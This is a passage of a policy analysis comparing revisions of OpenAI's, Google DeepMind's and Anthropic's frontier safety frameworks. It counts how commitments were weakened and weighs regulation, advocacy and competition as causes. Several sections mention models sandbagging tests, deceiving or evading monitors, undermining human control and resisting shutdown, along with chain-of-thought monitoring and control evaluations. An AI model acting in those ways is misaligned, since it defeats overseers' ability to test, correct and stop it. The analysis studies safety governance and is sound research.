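OpenAI has revised its safety framework only once, on 15 April 2025, when version 2 of the Preparedness Framework replaced the beta of December 2023. This was twelve weeks after the revocation. The revision partly supports both accounts. OpenAI dropped a promise to give governments access to its models, as the regulation-driven account predicts. It also loosened other promises after losing many of its leading safety staff, as the advocacy-driven account predicts. Competition explains one of the largest additions, a clause about competitors, better than either account.

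| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities OpenAI tests for | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk is Medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
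| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Mainly before release, with more automation |
| Outside checks | Independent audits; access for researchers and governments | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a model warrants them |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | Competitor clause |

### Persuasion and the other categories

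In version 2, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into "tracked" and "research" groups. It tests major new models for the tracked abilities and prepares safeguards against them. It only studies the research abilities, usually because it can't yet measure them well. To be tracked, an ability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

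Two of the research categories have long worried safety researchers. One is sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. The other is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the systems that monitor it. Executive Order 14110 did not require companies to report test results for either. OpenAI also added a list of safeguards against models that pursue harmful aims of their own, including models used only inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called this much better than the beta's single sentence on the subject, but criticised the safeguards as inadequate and too vague to be much of a commitment. These additions favour the advocacy-driven account only modestly, because studying an ability is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a model.

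Leaving an ability in the research group also gives OpenAI room to interpret its rules. In February 2026 a watchdog accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that its framework requires the safeguards in question only when a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

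The most controversial change was removing persuasion, which is now in neither group. In the beta, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and on investigating misuse after release.

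Experts disagreed about this decision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told them it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the harm from persuasion might be irreversible, since people who had been persuaded might not want to reverse it.

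Governments had been concerned about persuasion. In 2024, OpenAI and other companies signed voluntary agreements to stop people using their tools to manipulate voters. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, this was a major priority for Biden and for Democrats in Congress, whereas Trump's AI policy left safety out. European pressure on this point was also easing. Goldman and Kahn report that the latest draft of the EU Code of Practice had made testing for threats to democracy voluntary, to the dismay of some members of the European Parliament.

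In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI wrote that Meta's framework had partly informed its five criteria. Meta published that framework on 3 February 2025, so OpenAI probably settled the criteria that excluded persuasion after the revocation, unless Meta had shared a draft. All this favours the regulation-driven account. But according to Mowshowitz, other companies' frameworks had never covered persuasion, so researchers who cared most about mass casualties might also have cut it.

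### The rules for release

OpenAI's release limit changed less in practice than Goldman and Kahn's report suggests. They reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. But the limit in the OpenAI beta applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the company could already release a model with High abilities if its safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. Mowshowitz called the new wording a "rather large retreat" but concluded that it was not a functional change.

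OpenAI changed how it judges its safeguards. Under the beta, staff would compare a model's results on the same tests with and without safeguards. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed. A model that refuses to answer test questions may still help a user who gets around the refusals. Under version 2, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways a model could cause severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends whether to release the model. This method is better, but it makes OpenAI's promise less definite, because "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk.

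*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) criticises the framework for letting the chief executive overrule the committee and for encouraging the release of models with Medium abilities. Both criticisms apply equally to the beta, so they do little to explain why OpenAI revised it. OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its work. The main loss is that outsiders can no longer use the scale to follow a model's progress towards High.

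The new approach to testing reflects a faster pace of releases. OpenAI relies more on automated tests, which experts check with "deep dives". It argued that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training, which also makes a trigger based on computing power less useful. The Financial Times had reported a week earlier that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Neither governments nor safety advocates had asked for quicker tests, so competition and new technology are more likely causes.

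### The competitor clause

Under version 2, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer has a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the revision, gives four conditions:

- OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risks have changed;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements;
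- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and the last is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. Unlike METR's recommended version of 2023 and Anthropic's version of October 2024, the clause doesn't require the company to press for regulation. Safety advocates had wanted that requirement, so its absence suggests that they weren't the main influence on the clause.

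Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't use the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The four conditions don't apply to that judgement, so OpenAI could treat its own risk more leniently without announcing it.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn in response to the revision that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. OpenAI partly addressed this concern in the framework, writing that it would stay more protective than its rival to avoid such a race. That would keep OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards. But if several companies adopted the same clause, they could all weaken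 their safeguards in response to the least protective developer, while keeping them slightly stronger than that developer's.

The timing fits a competitive motive well. On 27 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring forward some releases in response to a cheap and powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had startled investors (Fortune, 2025). A company worried about falling behind would want a clause like this whether or not it expected regulation.

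### Two changes missing from the changelog

OpenAI published a changelog of twelve items with version 2, but Zhu identified two loosened promises that it never mentions. (Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on it.)

The first concerns models that OpenAI makes from other models. A developer can fine-tune a model with extra training, distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it, or quantise it by storing its weights less precisely. Under version 2, if the original model was below the High threshold, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This rule is sensible for most distilled and quantised models, which are usually no more capable than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can make a model much better at a particular task, and OpenAI might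 not notice the improvement without a test.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In the beta, OpenAI had promised to look for the worst case by testing versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning for tests only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and thought it better to remove a promise than to keep it and break it, but he said OpenAI should have been clearer about the change. He was still glad of the update overall, and pointed out that nobody had strictly required it.

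When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its testing policies, a spokesperson pointed to passages in the new framework. One passage applies the framework to any release that could plausibly reach a threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report covers the associated risks. That passage explains when OpenAI tests a model, but not why the company left the changes out of its changelog.

The second unmentioned change is more relevant to the two explanations. In the beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models more thoroughly. Version 2 drops this promise, along with the promise of independent audits of OpenAI's test results. OpenAI will now work with third parties to test a model's abilities if it decides the model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

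The clearest sign of fading government pressure would be a company dropping access for officials but keeping a more burdensome promise to stop development. OpenAI's revision comes close to this pattern. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, version 2 still requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Three facts weaken this evidence. The deleted promise of access covered outside researchers as well as governments, and safety advocates wanted that access too. The promise to halt did not require OpenAI to stop any work in April 2025, when it had no models at the Critical level. OpenAI also kept some ties to the government. It wrote in version 2 that it would consult US officials about nuclear and radiological risks, which it had moved to its research categories partly because much of the relevant information is classified. Its August 2024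 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute was separate from the framework, so deleting the promise of access did not end government testing.

### OpenAI's reasons for the revision

OpenAI gave four reasons for updating the framework: its models would soon be dangerous enough to need real safeguards, it was releasing models more often, more companies were building advanced AI, and it had learned from experience. None concerned regulation, but a company would probably give reasons like these whether its framework came from regulation or from safety advocacy.

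The first reason has some independent support. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its future models would carry a higher risk of helping people develop biological weapons (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). The company therefore had a practical need in April to decide what its safeguards would involve. Anthropic was making similar decisions that spring, shortly before it had to apply its ASL-3 standard.

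When OpenAI announced on 7 February that a revision was coming, it attributed the update to a year of real-world testing, expert feedback and new research, and said it would refine the risk thresholds and safeguards. Eighteen days after the revocation, it still described the American and British governments' tests of its o1 models as part of its progress on safety, but the framework it published ten weeks later did not include the promise of government access.

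In version 2, OpenAI also dropped its reference to the White House commitments it made in July 2023. In the beta, it had described the framework as one more way of meeting them. Anthropic still cited the commitments in RSP 2.1, published two weeks before version 2. Perhaps OpenAI saw less value in reminding readers of a Biden-era pledge, although in February it had reaffirmed its promises from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. This omission also counts slightly in favour of the regulation-driven account for OpenAI.

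### The departures of 2024

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts how OpenAI lost many of its safety leaders in the year before the revision. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on controlling AI smarter than humans, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In July the company moved Aleksander Mądry from his post as head of Preparedness, the team responsible for the framework. John Schulman, a co-founder who led work on alignment, joined Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage, who advised on readiness for human-level AI, resigned in October, and Lilian Weng, another safety leader, left in November.

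These departures came before the revision, so they allow a fair test of the prediction that companies with weaker safety staff loosen their frameworks more. OpenAI did loosen its framework more than Anthropic that spring. By Zhu's count, 30 of the 32 changes to the beta's existing promises weakened them, while Anthropic made only small changes in RSP 2.1 and 2.2.

The connection between the departures and the revision is less certain. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who succeeded Mądry, had also stepped down a few weeks before version 2 appeared, but a spokesperson told Obsolete that Quiñonero Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing it. OpenAI's remaining safety staff were therefore not simply overruled by people with other priorities. They may have wanted some of the changes, particularly the Safeguards Reports and the new research categories.

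The departures and the loosening may also have had the same cause. When Leike left, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If he was right, OpenAI's leaders had already begun to put releases first while Biden was president, which could have both driven safety staff away and weakened the framework. Competition would then be the underlying cause, and the loss of staff would have reduced internal resistance to the loosening.

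### Why one revision cannot separate the causes

Sixteen months passed between the beta and version 2, and every proposed cause changed in that time. Safety staff left between May and November 2024. The revocation followed in January 2025, and a week later Altman promised faster releases. Meanwhile, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold. There is no version in between, so readers can compare only the beta and version 2. Anthropic's record is more informative because the company widened its competitor clause in RSP 2.0, before the revocation.

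Counting the changes separately doesn't solve the problem, because the same people prepared them for the same document, and a dozen weakened promises might reflect one decision to make the framework more flexible. The strongest clues also support opposite accounts. If, for illustration, the loss of government access favours the regulation-driven account by 2 to 1 and the loosening after the departures favours the advocacy-driven account by 2 to 1, together they leave the odds unchanged. The competitor clause hardly changes the odds either, because a company facing competitive pressure might add one under either account.

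Later documents do not yet allow a direct comparison. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Dated drafts of version 2 would be more useful, because they could show whether OpenAI decided to drop government access before or after the November 2024 election.

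## Evidence from texts: Google DeepMind's revisions of February and September 2025

Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025, which makes its reasons easier to trace than OpenAI's. It published FSF 2.0 on 4 February, fifteen days after the revocation, and must have written most of it while Biden was president. It published FSF 3.0 on 22 September, eight months into Trump's AI policy and ten weeks after the EU published its Code of Practice. Safety researchers' ideas are easy to recognise in the February version. The September version shares distinctive phrases with the Code and strengthens some safeguards while loosening others.

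### FSF 2.0

Google DeepMind had a timetable before the revocation. When it announced the first version of its framework in May 2024, it wrote that it aimed to have the framework fully in use by early 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which announced FSF 2.0, attributed the changes to work with experts in industry, academia and government, and to the company's experience of applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. The announcement called the Seoul commitments "an important step" and did not mention American policy.

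Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) recommends a level of security for each capability threshold, using RAND's five-level scale. Models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks get level 2, which includes measures such as controlling who can reach the weights. A model that substantially speeds up AI research gets level 3, and one that can automate it entirely gets level 4, which should stop most attacks by states. Google DeepMind reasons that people with few resources would gain from a model that helps with weapons but probably couldn't steal it, whereas a thief with enough computing power could soon use a model that speeds up or automates AI research to build something far more dangerous. The company describes these levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, which is not quite a promise to apply them itself.

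FSF 2.0 also has a single procedure for releasing any model that reaches a threshold for misuse. Staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A governance body must approve the safety case before general release, and staff keep updating it afterwards. The first FSF had different levels of protection for different dangers, and Google DeepMind said it changed this because every threshold deserved the thorough process.

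The third change was a first approach to deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model reaches the lower of two thresholds if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out it seriously undermining control. At this threshold, software monitors the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs of such behaviour. A model at the higher threshold could evade this monitoring too, and for such models the company offered only further research. It wanted developers to check their monitoring with control evaluations, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards as a hostile model would.

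This material came largely from safety researchers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had developed control evaluations, and Google DeepMind thanked Redwood, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Safety Institute for their input. Executive Order 14110 had not called for companies to prepare for models that hide their intentions. Google DeepMind could have cut the section without consequence after the order was revoked, but it published the section and advertised it as "industry leading". This modestly favours the advocacy-driven account. However, the commitment required little of the company in February 2025, because it did not say that any of its models had reached even the lower threshold.

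FSF 2.0 also has an escape clause. Google DeepMind wrote that some measures would protect society only if all the relevant companies took them, and that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. In the announcement, it called security a "collective-action problem". If one company guards its weights and others don't, a thief can steal from the others. The usual solution is a rule that binds everyone, but the company called for "common industry standards" and did not ask for a law. A safety advocate counting on regulation would probably have asked for one, as Anthropic did when it widened its competitor clause.

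### What FSF 3.0 added

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) adds a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of conversations, and so cause harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only level 2 security, arguing that such harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

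The company also extended its safety reviews to some models that it uses only internally. A model that can do AI research may be dangerous before release, because it could help build and run the next generation of models. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that misaligned models might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down. Under FSF 3.0, once a model reaches a threshold for AI research, a governance body must approve a safety case before any large internal deployment as well as before release. FSF 3.0 also requires approval for external deployments in general, whereas FSF 2.0 required it only for general release to the public.

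These reviews are more demanding than anything in FSF 2.0's section on deception, but that section itself became weaker. In February the company called automated monitoring "an effective mitigation" for the lower threshold. In September it called monitoring "one possible mitigation", dropped the instructions on control evaluations and described the whole section as "illustrative only". A model that could deceive its overseers but had not yet sped up AI research would therefore trigger no definite duty. The company partly fixed this in FSF 3.1 in April 2026.

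### What FSF 3.0 loosened

Several thresholds became vaguer, and two of them lost a number.

| Ability | Threshold in FSF 2.0 | Threshold in FSF 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating cyberattacks | Drastically cuts the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations | No separate threshold |
| Helping with major cyberattacks | Cuts the attackers' costs by a factor of ten or more | Helps enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
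| Speeding up AI research | Can speed up progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Has sped up progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Automating AI research | Automates the whole process at a competitive cost | Automates the work of any Google team improving AI abilities, at a similar cost |

The "2x" in the threshold for speeding up AI research was only an example, but critics could have pointed to it if progress had doubled and Google DeepMind had done nothing. The company now decides what "substantially" means. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a framework should state how much risk a company will accept, partly because a stated limit makes any later weakening visible.

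The same threshold also became narrower. In FSF 2.0 it covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research, but in FSF 3.0 it covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. This weakens the new internal reviews, because the company is already using the model by the time the speed-up has happened. Early-warning tests may prompt action sooner, but the company sets their alert levels.

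Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its thresholds to pick out the most critical threats. Zhu contrasts this description with the company's removal of the "2x". The description is fair for the threshold on automating research, since it's easier to judge whether a model can replace a Google team than whether it can run the whole "AI R&D pipeline". It does not fit the two thresholds from which the company removed the numbers.

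FSF 3.0 is also less specific about who makes decisions. FSF 2.0 named three bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous model: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council. FSF 3.0 assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but an outsider can no longer tell whether safety specialists or compliance staff make the final decision. FSF 3.0 also weakens two smaller promises. It says staff "may" update a safety case after release, where FSF 2.0 said "will", and it omits a sentence saying that the company might put further development on hold until it had adequate protections.

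None of these losses fits the simplest regulation-driven account, which predicts that companies drop promises to governments first. Google DeepMind kept its aim of telling the authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious unaddressed risk. It also added a line about consulting governments on development and release, five months after OpenAI dropped its promise of government access. This is only weak evidence against that account, because "aim to share" and "may engage" commit the company to very little, so it had nothing to gain by deleting them.

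### Research or the EU Code

Google DeepMind clearly had the EU Code in mind when it drafted FSF 3.0. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with the most capable models, companies are to reassess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it "has been or will be materially undermined". Google DeepMind's rule for updates has the same timing and almost the same wording. Both documents also refer to safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", in that order. At one point FSF 3.0 uses the Code's legal term, "systemic risk", where the company elsewhere writes "severe risk". None of these phrases is in FSF 2.0. AI companies commented on drafts of the Code, so some of the wording could have come from Google, but either way the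 two texts are connected.

Compliance with the Code does not explain everything in FSF 3.0. The European Commission also asks for a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, estimates of when the company expects to reach higher levels of risk, and a description of who is responsible for managing that risk. FSF 3.0 lists past versions but has no changelog or estimates, and it is less specific about responsibility than FSF 2.0 because it no longer names the company's councils. Google could give this information to the EU's AI Office separately, but a company revising its framework purely to comply would hardly have removed those names.

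Google DeepMind's new manipulation threshold overlaps with the Code and uses the Code's term, harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires companies to assess four risks in every case: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind probably knew about the last category well before July, because METR listed it in a sample framework based mainly on the Code's third draft, from that March.

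The company's own explanation does not mention the EU. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the threshold "builds on and operationalizes research we've done" on how generative AI manipulates people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that when a reporter asked what Google was doing about the danger, a spokesperson described new tests that included studies with human participants. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, later reported nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told AI models to manipulate people who were making decisions, for example about simulated investments or dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. The company used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro.

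The nine studies may reflect an interest in the risk apart from regulation, since copying a heading from a regulation would take far less work. They could also help with compliance, because the Code requires state-of-the-art tests for each risk. No public document shows which reason came first. Most likely, researchers already had a definition and some methods, and the Code gave the company a reason to turn them into a threshold in September 2025.

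OpenAI's decision makes a purely regulatory explanation harder to defend. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own in September, under the same federal government. Easing pressure from Washington could explain only OpenAI's change. European pressure could explain Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI signed the same Code, as did Anthropic, whose RSP has never had a threshold for persuasion. Timing accounts for part of the difference, because the Code was still a draft when OpenAI revised its framework. One company might also include its legal duties in its main framework, while another keeps them in a separate compliance framework. If so, the contrast reflects where companies record their commitments more than how much they worry about manipulation.

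The reviews of internal deployments are slightly better evidence for the advocacy-driven account. Safety researchers had long worried about accelerated AI research, and it is not among the four risks that the Code requires every company to assess. But Google DeepMind could easily have anticipated a similar requirement in California. Newsom signed SB 53 a week after FSF 3.0 appeared, and the law, as Stelling and colleagues note, requires large developers to describe how they manage risk, including the risk from internal use.

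### Three competitor clauses

With FSF 3.0, all three companies had provisions that tied their own safeguards to those of their rivals. Zhu treats Google DeepMind's provision as new in FSF 3.0, which is correct for release decisions but not for security. In FSF 2.0, the company had already reserved the right to adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not contributed to severe harm.

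| Version and date | What rivals must have done | What the company may do | Duties attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Passed a threshold, or come close, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangers the world | Lower its safeguards | Admit how high the overall risk is; invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
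| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed; announce the adjustment; avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, FSF 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Released a similarly capable model with few safeguards, or secured a similar model no better | Judge that its own release adds little risk, or that its security is adequate | None beyond its normal internal reviews |
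| Anthropic, RSP 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Failed to adopt the stronger safeguards, while Anthropic has no clear lead | Proceed with its own, weaker plan | If it relies on rivals' risk, compare safeguards publicly and describe its efforts to encourage regulation |

Google DeepMind's clause has the fewest conditions. The company doesn't promise a public announcement, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's weak safeguards had influenced a release.

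Google DeepMind's clause is narrower than the others in two respects, though. In release decisions, the comparison with rivals applies to misuse, such as help with weapons, but not to models that speed up AI research. The comparison on security applies to both. The company also dropped FSF 2.0's statement that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on what others did.

Anthropic defended its 2024 clause by arguing that the company would add little to a danger that already existed, and the same argument applies to Google DeepMind's clause. But small additions accumulate when several companies make them. Suppose the first public model able to help with a certain weapon raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 1.5%, and each similar model after it adds 0.1 percentage points. If five more companies released such models, each could judge its own contribution to be minor, yet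 the chance of an attack would have doubled to 2%. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time".

The spread of these clauses suggests that competition affected all three companies, whatever had led them to write frameworks. They had different safety staff and dropped different promises in 2025, yet each allowed for its rivals' behaviour. The three cases are not fully independent evidence, because the companies read one another's frameworks. Google DeepMind links to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's in its first footnote, and it may simply have followed their example.

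Competitive pressure could have produced these provisions, like OpenAI's clause, whether the frameworks originated in regulation or in safety advocacy. The revocation is unlikely to have caused them. No federal rule had required rivals to have safeguards before January 2025 either, so a company that feared less careful competitors had much the same reason to write such a clause under Biden, and Anthropic did write one then.

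## Evidence from counts: how many commitments weakened before and after the revocation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each weakened some commitments after January 2025 and strengthened others, so a reader could support either account by choosing the right examples. Counting every change avoids that problem. The best available count suggests that the companies weakened their commitments at about the same rate before and after the revocation, but only one of the revisions it includes predates the revocation.

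### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies and recorded what happened to each commitment. A commitment here is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". A company could keep, strengthen, weaken or remove a commitment, move it to another document or a list of recommendations, or add a new one. The comparison produced 710 entries.

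The count includes only material changes, which are those that alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, how much the company discloses, or what must follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, unlike renumbering a section. Excluding additions, the companies changed 306 commitments and weakened 230 of them, or 75%. That total includes the commitments they removed or moved elsewhere.

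Two of the rules raise this figure. Zhu codes a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, and leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share to 70%. If a company drops one safeguard and introduces a different one, the first counts as a removal and the second as an addition, so nothing counts as strengthened. Both rules apply equally to early and late revisions, so they distort the overall level more than the comparison over time.

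One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Three fresh runs of the same model agreed closely about the direction of changes, scoring 0.90 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhu re-examined all 249 entries on which any run had disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty entries. The share of weakenings in that sample was 77% and 78% under their codes, compared with 85% under Zhu's.

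The main limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. The Claude models may make the same mistakes as one another, and 117 of the 306 changes come from the policies of Anthropic, which makes the models. But coding errors would bias the comparison only if they affected early and late revisions differently.

### Before and after January 2025

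Zhu divides the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and finds that companies weakened 78% of the commitments they changed before that date and 72% of those they changed after it. To test the effect of the revocation, the next table regroups the figures for the five revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the main count. The percentages in the table are calculated from Zhu's figures.

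| Revision | Date | Earlier commitments | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Weakened, as a share of those changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
| *Revocation* | *January 2025* | | | | | |
| Preparedness Framework, beta to version 2 | April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| FSF 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% |
| RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
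| FSF 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |

While the executive order was in force, Anthropic weakened 47 of the 57 commitments it changed, or 82%. In the year after the revocation, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together weakened 47 of 56, or 84%. (Another of Zhu's tables lists 23 changed commitments for FSF 3.0 instead of 24, which would make the later share 85%.) Adding the two revisions from 2026 makes the later share 83%. The four other companies in the study revised their frameworks only after the revocation, and including them lowers the later share to 73%.

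The share started at 82%, so it had little room to rise. Two other measures calculated from Zhu's figures leave more room. One is the weakened commitments as a share of all commitments in the earlier versions, including those the companies didn't change. The other counts additions as changes too.

| Weakened commitments as a share of | RSP 2.0 | The two revisions of 2025 | All four later revisions |
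|---|---|---|---|
| Changed commitments | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| All commitments in the earlier versions | 64% | 64% | 60% |
| All changes, including additions | 59% | 64% | 58% |

None of these measures shows a large increase, which is evidence against the idea that federal pressure had been making the companies keep their promises.

The October 2024 changes were not all minor. In the first RSP, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In RSP 2.0, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, and it would pause only after trying other measures. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced" and says the company kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without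 adequate safeguards.

The high rate of weakening in 2024 is also hard to explain with the advocacy-driven account, because Anthropic employed some of the policy's strongest supporters. Competition and experience with the rules affected companies before and after January 2025, so they explain a steady rate of weakening more easily than either account does.

### Why one earlier revision is a weak baseline

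A single revision by one company cannot establish a normal rate of weakening. Even if every change were independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference between 82% and 84% would run from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 15. The uncertainty is larger than that because one decision can weaken many commitments. In RSP 3.0, for example, Anthropic decided to stop making certain promises unilaterally, so it dropped its promises to pause training and to delete a model's weights, which are two entries in the count.

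Comparing Anthropic's revisions only with each other gives a different result. Anthropic weakened 82% of the commitments it changed in RSP 2.0 and 93% of those it changed in RSP 3.0. As a share of all earlier commitments, the weakened ones rose from 64% to 81%. This increase is the best support in the counts for the regulation-driven account. But RSP 3.0 came thirteen months after the revocation, and Anthropic had made only small changes in between. By then its models were also much closer to the thresholds that would have triggered its most expensive commitments.

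The date of RSP 2.0 also complicates the comparison. Anthropic published it in October 2024, shortly after the veto of Senate Bill 1047, though it had probably written most of the revision before the veto. If the veto made the company feel freer to loosen its policy, government pressure had already eased by the time RSP 2.0 was published, and similar rates of weakening before and after January 2025 would be less surprising under the regulation-driven account.

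Zhu also did not trace the changes in RSP 2.1, RSP 2.2 or FSF 2.0. FSF 2.0 would be the most useful of these, because Google DeepMind must have written most of it under Biden. Tracing it would provide something close to a baseline for a second company. The two RSP revisions would show how Anthropic changed its policy in the first months after the revocation. Zhu did trace RSP 3.1 as a separate check and found four weakened commitments, one addition and no strengthening, too few to affect the totals.

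Zhu does not break down weakenings by subject, so the published figures also can't show whether companies mainly dropped what governments had asked for. The category that includes government access, outside tests and audits has 20 material changes across the seven companies, the fewest of nine categories. Most material changes were therefore about other subjects, but companies may have made few promises about outside access in the first place.

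### FSF 3.1

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision is the only one of the five that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. The revised *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "Tracked Capability Levels", lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is FSF 2.0's lower threshold for deceptive models under a new name.

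The second threshold makes up for some of what the section on deception lost in FSF 3.0. Once a model reaches it, the company will periodically assess the risk that the model acts against its developers' wishes, including when staff use it for sensitive internal work. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

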